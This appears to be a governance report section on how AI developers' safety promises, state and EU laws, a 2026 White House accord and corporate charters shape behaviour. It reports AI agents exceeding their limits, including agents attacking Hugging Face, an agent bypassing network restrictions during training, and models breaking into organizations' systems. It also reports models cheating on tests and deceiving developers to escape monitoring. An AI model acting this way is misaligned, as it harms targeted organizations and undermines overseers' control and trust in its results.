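
### What the surviving promises had in common

| Case | Cost of keeping the limit | Public pressure beforehand? | Outcome |
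|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Maven, 2018 | A small contract, and perhaps later military work | Yes | Google left |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Some services to one customer | Yes | Microsoft ended them |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety report, 2025 | A later release or a faster report | Little | Google published late |
| Google and drone swarms, 2026 | A chance at prize money | Apparently none | Google withdrew |
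| Google and classified Gemini, 2026 | A $200 million contract, and possible government retaliation | Yes | Google signed |

Publicity helped at Microsoft and during Maven, but it did not stop the classified deal, and the drone contest shows that a company can hold back without it. The size of the potential loss fits the cases better. Google and Microsoft refused work when they had little to lose, and Google gave way when the customer had just shown that it would punish a refusal. The late Gemini report is an exception, because waiting three weeks would have been a small loss for Google, though it might have seemed a large one in a race with OpenAI.

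Employees who are hard to replace probably have more influence than others, but no case clearly shows it. Thousands of ordinary staff signed the Maven petition, and nobody outside Google knows whether a star researcher threatened to leave over its Pentagon agreement. Customers may also have influence. Nolan reports that after users boycotted ChatGPT over OpenAI's own Pentagon contract, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

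Five cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, especially since three of them involve Google and the Pentagon. They are also only the cases that became public. If nobody had shown Bloomberg the drone contest records, Google's withdrawal would have looked like a staffing decision. Journalists may have missed other refusals or broken promises.

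## What do AI laws and the White House accord add?

AI laws make a company's published safety framework binding, but they leave the company to write most of it. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. New York will be able to do the same from January 2027, and Illinois will require an outside audit from 2028. The European Union's AI Act carries much larger fines and lets the European Commission demand that a company withdraw a model. The White House accord of September 2026 sets higher expectations for boards than the state laws do, but nobody can enforce it directly, and Microsoft and Amazon haven't signed it.

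### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Lawmakers found in the act that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

The law covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, anyone the developer controls, or anyone under the same control.

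If Meta moved Meta Superintelligence Labs into a new subsidiary with no revenue, the subsidiary would still be a large developer, because Meta's revenue would count too. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors, though the definition requires control, which most investors lack.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and internal governance. It must also cover how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. But the company picks the thresholds, and the law doesn't require board approval or give anyone a veto.

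The company must publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of the risk assessments, no later than the model's release. Google could no longer easily justify a delay like the one with Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card by calling the release experimental. The law exempts sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation, but that would be a strained description of offering a model to anyone with a free account.

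Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage. The only other kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Based on what is publicly known, Google and Meta probably didn't have to report their models' 2026 intrusions.

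### How a promise becomes a duty

Google's framework shows how the law changes the status of a voluntary commitment.

1. In May 2024 Google voluntarily promised to publish a safety framework. Nobody could enforce that promise.
2. Google's framework now says that someone with authority must accept a safety case before the company releases a model with dangerous capabilities.
3. Under SB 53, Google must comply with its framework. If this is the document it uses for that purpose, releasing such a model without an accepted safety case would be illegal.
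4. Google would have to summarize its assessments when it released the model. An honest summary could reveal the violation, and a false one would be a second violation.
5. The state's attorney general could sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature. Nobody else can bring that claim.
6. If Alphabet's directors knew about the violation and let it continue, a shareholder could accuse them of disloyalty under Delaware law.

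Directors may worry more about the last step than the company does about the fine. Alphabet took in $1 million about every 78 seconds in 2025. An earlier version of the bill set a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Even that would have been far less than the cost of a long delay.

Proving that Google skipped a required approval is much easier than proving that it approved a model whose risk was unacceptable. A company therefore has a reason to write a vague framework, or to publish a modest one for California and make more ambitious promises elsewhere. Whatever its reason, Google left the state with less to enforce when it stopped naming its review councils in its framework.

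Companies can still weaken a rule just before they release a model, as long as they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The release report might reveal the change sooner.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. The law would therefore probably not help anyone who objected to how the Pentagon uses Gemini.

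### What whistleblowers get

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. The company can't punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them. SB 53 doesn't protect reports to journalists, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

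An employee who sues over retaliation must show that her disclosure probably contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way without the disclosure. She can also ask for a court order before trial, which could let her keep her job while the case continues.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update each whistleblower monthly on the investigation. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with the company's officers and directors, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it. This part of SB 53 affects a board most directly, because directors who receive a report that executives ignored a failed test can't later claim they weren't told.

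At Meta, complaints about the framework are due to go to Wang and others. If Wang is legally an officer, Meta must leave him out of the quarterly sharing of any complaint that accuses him. But SB 53 doesn't clearly stop him from seeing such a complaint when it first arrives.

### New York and Illinois

The governor signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Most of the act closely follows California's law, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

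The main addition is a dedicated office within New York's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules on reporting and publication. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them. A private company has to list everyone with an interest of at least 5 percent, but for a developer with a listed parent the threshold is 50 percent. If "interest" means a share of ownership rather than of votes, Meta would not have to list Zuckerberg, who controls the company with 13 or 14 percent of its shares.

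Illinois requires an annual audit, unlike California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that whistleblower protections start in January 2027 and the framework and audit duties in January 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text that the state senate passed, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars audit fees that depend on the findings. The auditor must see the unredacted documents and report whether the developer has substantially complied. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out the rules and given them enough authority. The developer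 then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report, with redactions.

An auditor at Meta would therefore have to consider whether the director of alignment and risk has enough authority when he works under Wang. She couldn't order Meta to change anything, but a published finding that he lacked authority would embarrass the company and be useful to a shareholder suing after an accident.

The state laws may not last. An executive order tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and New York's and California's laws could be prime targets, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the federal government would need a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one.

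### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine their developers since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce those risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

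The Act doesn't specify which people in the company should do this. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring systemic risks, and for checking that the whole process works. Oversight belongs to the board or another suitable independent body. Signatories also agree to give the people responsible enough staff, money and information to do the work.

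Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Meta refused, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, but Meta has to show this another way and can expect more questions from the Commission. Meta also never promised to divide responsibility for risk, so the Commission can't hold it to that commitment.

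Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3 percent of 2025 revenue would be about $12 billion. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. No state official has a comparable power under the three American laws.

| Law | What it adds inside the company | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
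|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A binding framework, and whistleblower reports to directors | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | A binding framework, and a regulator that can write more rules | Mainly the state attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois, mostly from 2028 | A binding framework and a yearly outside audit | Mainly the state attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
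| EU AI Act | Risk management, with responsibilities set out in a voluntary code | European Commission | 3 percent of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Pichai signed for Google and Zuckerberg for Meta (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The other four companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Nadella and Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

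Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord calls for a specific committee to oversee AI, which Alphabet's board had opposed in June when a shareholder proposed it. Alphabet could probably use its new risk and compliance committee, and Meta could use an existing committee of independent directors, so neither would necessarily have to appoint anyone new.

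The committee's role doesn't include approving releases. But auditors' reports to a committee would be board papers, which shareholders in a Delaware company can usually inspect if they have good grounds to suspect wrongdoing. The accord might therefore make an oversight lawsuit easier to bring, even though it creates no legal duty.

On December 3 the White House announced deadlines after officials met the signatories, according to CNA (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they would monitor their models by December 31. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The commitment on boards is weaker, because the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by January 31. The White House didn't list Microsoft or Amazon among the companies at the meeting, and neither appears to have joined the accord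 since September.

### Could the FTC punish a broken pledge?

The FTC can treat a broken pledge as deception if the pledge was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

If Google announced in January that an independent auditor was checking Gemini's controls when it hadn't hired one, that would be a false statement of fact, and a business choosing an AI supplier might well rely on it. The FTC would have a harder case if Google missed the December deadline without claiming otherwise. Google could argue that it made the pledge to the government and that customers never relied on it. The FTC could respond by citing the accord's language about developing technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI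 Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If the board committee didn't meet until March, the FTC would have almost no case, because the companies promised only to aim for January.

Even a successful case would probably end in a consent order with no fine for the first offense. The FTC might also be reluctant to bring a case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead Trump's new AI task force, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and Trump wants AI companies to police themselves. Members of the public can't sue under the FTC Act.

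A company that lies about its auditor may face greater legal risk from California. The state's SB 53 bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. California could seek a penalty for the first violation, without waiting for an order and a second offense.

### Is self-policing enough?

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues for leaving much of this work to private bodies because he thinks government is too slow for a technology that changes this quickly. Several rules used computing power to decide which models to cover, so they missed early reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. SB 53 partly deals with this by counting that later training. Ball would rather regulate the company than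 each model, since companies change less often and can keep updating their safeguards.

The accord fits part of that argument because it applies to companies, which can change a test as soon as they learn that it doesn't work. But Ball wants the government to authorize and supervise competing private bodies that certify developers. Joining would be voluntary and would protect a developer from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The accord has no such protection and no supervised certifiers. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't name a common auditor or set a testing method, so each company can choose an auditor and negotiate what the audit covers.

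Voluntary commitments to the White House also have a mixed record, as the dispute over Google's late Gemini report showed. The accord has no penalty for leaving and no rule about what happens if an auditor finds a serious problem. The signatories' plan to meet and agree on standards also creates an antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed such suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

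The critics have the stronger case as long as the accord stands alone. But flexible rules can be enforceable. Under SB 53, Google can rewrite its framework whenever it likes but has to obey the current version. If Google added the accord's outside audit to that framework, California could fine it for skipping an audit. Google doesn't have to add it, and the risk of fines gives its lawyers an obvious reason to advise against doing so.

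## Do developers with a mission charter behave differently?

OpenAI and Anthropic announced more pauses in 2026 than the AI units of listed technology companies did, and they promised outside evaluators more access. But they also had serious accidents, and Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development if its safeguards weren't ready. A public benefit charter lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but six companies are too few to show how much difference that makes.

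### How the developers score

Seven outside experts graded nine AI developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3 from public documents and a survey of the companies. It averaged the experts' grades on the American scale, where an A is 4 points and an F is 0.

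| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 |

The two developers with charters ranked first and second. But OpenAI beat Google DeepMind by only 0.27 points, less than the 0.69 points by which Google DeepMind beat Meta. The institute did not grade Microsoft or Amazon.

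A charter can directly raise a company's score on the index, because one of the four governance indicators is whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. But the four companies rank in the same order without the governance grades. Their other five letter grades average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind and 1.0 for Meta.

The institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and that poor disclosure can be mistaken for poor safety. Companies also get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Jaan Tallinn, the former DeepMind director, co-founded the institute and was an early investor in Anthropic, but he isn't one of the graders. The evidence also predates the most important events of 2026.

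The listed companies did better on the quality of their whistleblowing policies. Out of 10, Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. Google got full marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, while Anthropic got zero. However, Google's score relies on its own survey answers, and the reviewers found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had treated dissenting employees worse than their policies implied.

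How the developers' models rank depends on the test. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, measured how often models cheat to get a good score, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and two of Anthropic's models 4.1 percent, against 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Flash is one of Google's smaller models, so comparing it with OpenAI's flagship is a little unfair. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, has chaired the safety committee on OpenAI's board.

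### Who slowed down in 2026?

OpenAI stopped work most often, and it had the most obvious reasons to. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it suspended for two weeks some of the training that prepares models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

On September 20, another OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models use tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

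OpenAI then canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by late November, so the cancellation probably delayed OpenAI by weeks, though the company may have lost sales in the meantime.

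After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests for similar problems and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

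An earlier decision is better evidence that Anthropic behaves differently. In April it released its Mythos model only to a handful of trusted organizations, because the model was so good at finding security flaws, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Anthropic gave up sales before it knew of any accident. But a listed company might have done the same, since widespread hacking with its model would badly damage its business.

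Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Zuckerberg cited the delay as an example while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together. The delay shows that a founder with voting control can hold a model back, but Meta has disclosed much less about its reasons than OpenAI did about its pauses.

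| Developer | Training paused in 2026 | Release delayed or limited | Access for outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Riskier environments, for several weeks | Mythos, limited to selected organizations | Promised permanent, employee-level access |
| OpenAI | Several pauses from August | GPT-6.1 Astra, canceled | Made the same promise; four narrower assessments so far |
| Google DeepMind | None announced | Gemini 4 Argon, limited at first | An outside auditor under the White House accord |
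| Meta | None announced | A Muse model, delayed | An outside auditor under the White House accord |
| Microsoft AI | None announced | None known | No comparable promise known |
| Amazon | None announced | None known | No comparable promise known |

Google may have limited Argon partly for safety reasons. It doesn't appear to have announced a training pause after Gemini got into three companies' systems in May.

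Support for slowing down didn't divide chartered developers from listed ones either. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow its progress, Altman agreed and Musk posted "Dario is right." Hassabis, whose support doesn't commit Google, said the direction was right but the details needed work.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis each backed the option of a pause, but only if several companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that outsiders could verify. The Future of Life Institute points out that none of them promised to pause first.

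### Letting outsiders in

Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

The arrangements are useful but much narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will choose its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

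Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about her managers would probably hesitate to contact Apollo under that rule.

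OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, sets out these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He concludes that OpenAI has chosen good evaluators but hasn't kept Altman's promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

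No listed parent is known to have offered even this much. OpenAI did not keep Altman's promise, despite its charter. OpenAI links the assessments to the White House accord, which Google and Meta also signed.

### Chartered developers also change their minds

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. In February 2026 it rewrote this policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let less careful ones get ahead. But the change removes the promise when competitors are close, which is when a promise to pause matters most.

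OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Anthropic's charter didn't protect its promise because the promise was in a company policy, not the charter.

The chartered developers also split over military work. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and lost business, while OpenAI accepted similar terms, as did the listed companies Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

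xAI shows that a company can drop the legal form too. It used to be a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to a public benefit corporation, and gave up that status no later than August 2025. It had still described itself as one in court that May. xAI got an F in the 2026 index, but it also stopped answering the institute's survey, so the grade says little about what losing the status did.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, the day the company announced the outside assessments. He alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. He blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking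 Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that is supposed to protect OpenAI's mission, among the defendants. Bonta relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, which also apply to companies without a charter. If he wins, California could try the same arguments against Google or Meta after a similar accident.

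### The case for a listed parent

Alphabet can afford to delay a model release. A delay that cost it $5 billion would equal less than five days of its 2025 revenue, and advertising would still fund its researchers. Anthropic depends on selling its models, and it made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, according to an estimate that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. A developer with such large commitments has a strong reason to release its next model on time, regardless of its charter.

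Large listed companies also have audited accounts, experienced compliance departments and years of practice dealing with regulators. Google's good score for handling complaints about executives may reflect that experience. OpenAI and Anthropic have had to build compliance departments while growing extremely fast.

A rich parent company can also pay for the damage it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that a company takes too little care if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. If a company has $20 billion and risks causing $100 billion of harm, the last $80 billion doesn't affect its calculations. Alphabet's data centers, cash and advertising business would give injured people and regulators much more to collect from. OpenAI's high valuation depends on confidence in its models, and a terrible accident would reduce that confidence just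 as the claims arrived.

### The case against one

Nobody at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon has a legal duty to put the public's safety first. An AI risk that would ruin a smaller developer can be too small to matter to these companies' investors. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders can replace any director who insists on caution. Income from other businesses lets these companies pay for a delay, but it also helps them survive the cost of an accident.

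OpenAI has stronger legal protections than these companies, at least on paper. When it restructured in October 2025, California secured commitments that the company would prioritize safety and use charitable assets for their intended purpose, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security questions, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release. None of the listed parents has given a similar power to a body outside its shareholders' control. It isn't clear, though, whether the committee had any part in OpenAI's 2026 pauses.

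A wealthy listed parent may well be the safer owner when it comes to accidents that a company could pay for. Its money matters much less in a catastrophe too large for any company to compensate, because the threat of damages then does little to make anyone careful. For such catastrophes, it would be better to have directors who are allowed to act for the public's sake and someone who can replace them if they don't. OpenAI and Anthropic have more of both, but their conduct so far gives only modest grounds for confidence that they will use these powers.

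### Why six companies can't settle it

Both chartered developers announced training pauses in 2026, and none of the four listed parents did. If two of the six companies had announced pauses at random, the chance that both would have charters would be one in fifteen. This is suggestive but weak evidence, especially since anyone comparing the companies could have chosen which conduct to compare after seeing the results.

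The companies also differ in ways other than their charters. Developers of more capable models have more reasons to pause, and OpenAI and Anthropic have often had the most capable ones. Google might have paused training without telling anyone. OpenAI paused after accidents, so counting pauses as good behavior could credit it for having had more to fix. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to found a company with a charter, so their beliefs might explain both the charter and the caution.

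The best evidence would come from following one company through a change in its legal position. Anthropic may provide some, because it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. It is now a listed company with a mission charter. If it becomes less willing to delay models, pressure from investors would be one likely explanation, though competition could have the same effect.

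### What if Alphabet became a public benefit corporation?

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. They must also report to shareholders on the last two at least every two years.

This would change the answer in the earlier example, where a six-month delay was worth far more to society than to the company. The board of a public benefit corporation could safely write in its minutes that it chose the delay for the public's sake. It could also release the model without the delay if it had honestly weighed the danger, because the law requires the board to balance interests but doesn't set how much weight safety should get.

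Conversion would be easy for the founders. Alphabet's board would have to propose a charter change, and holders of a majority of all the votes would have to approve it. Delaware required two thirds until 2020. Page and Brin at Alphabet, and Zuckerberg at Meta, could therefore normally approve the change without other shareholders' votes, and could later reverse it in the same way.

Amazon's managers would need broad support from investors, because uncast votes count against the change. If shareholders cast 80 percent of the votes, 62.5 percent of those would have to be in favor. For Microsoft, the nearest equivalent under Washington law is the social purpose corporation. Becoming one generally takes a two-thirds vote, and by default directors may consider the social purpose but do not have to.

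A listed company can convert to a public benefit corporation. Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, did so in 2021. That year, shareholders at Alphabet and Facebook voted down proposals to convert.

Only shareholders could enforce the new duty. At a listed company, they need to hold 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $298 a share, $2 million is about 6,700 Alphabet shares, which a pension fund could easily hold. But a court would defer to the board much as it does under the business judgment rule, and directors would normally owe no damages for balancing profit and the mission badly. A shareholder could ask for a court order instead, but so could one who thought the board was too cautious, because the directors have to consider profit too.

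The public would gain no right to sue, and conversion alone would not give an attorney general the oversight California has over OpenAI's charitable assets. Alphabet would come closer to OpenAI's arrangement if a foundation could choose its directors. Page and Brin couldn't give a foundation that power just by donating their shares, because Class B shares generally become Class A shares, with one vote each, when transferred. They would first have to change the charter, or agree by contract to vote as the foundation instructed.
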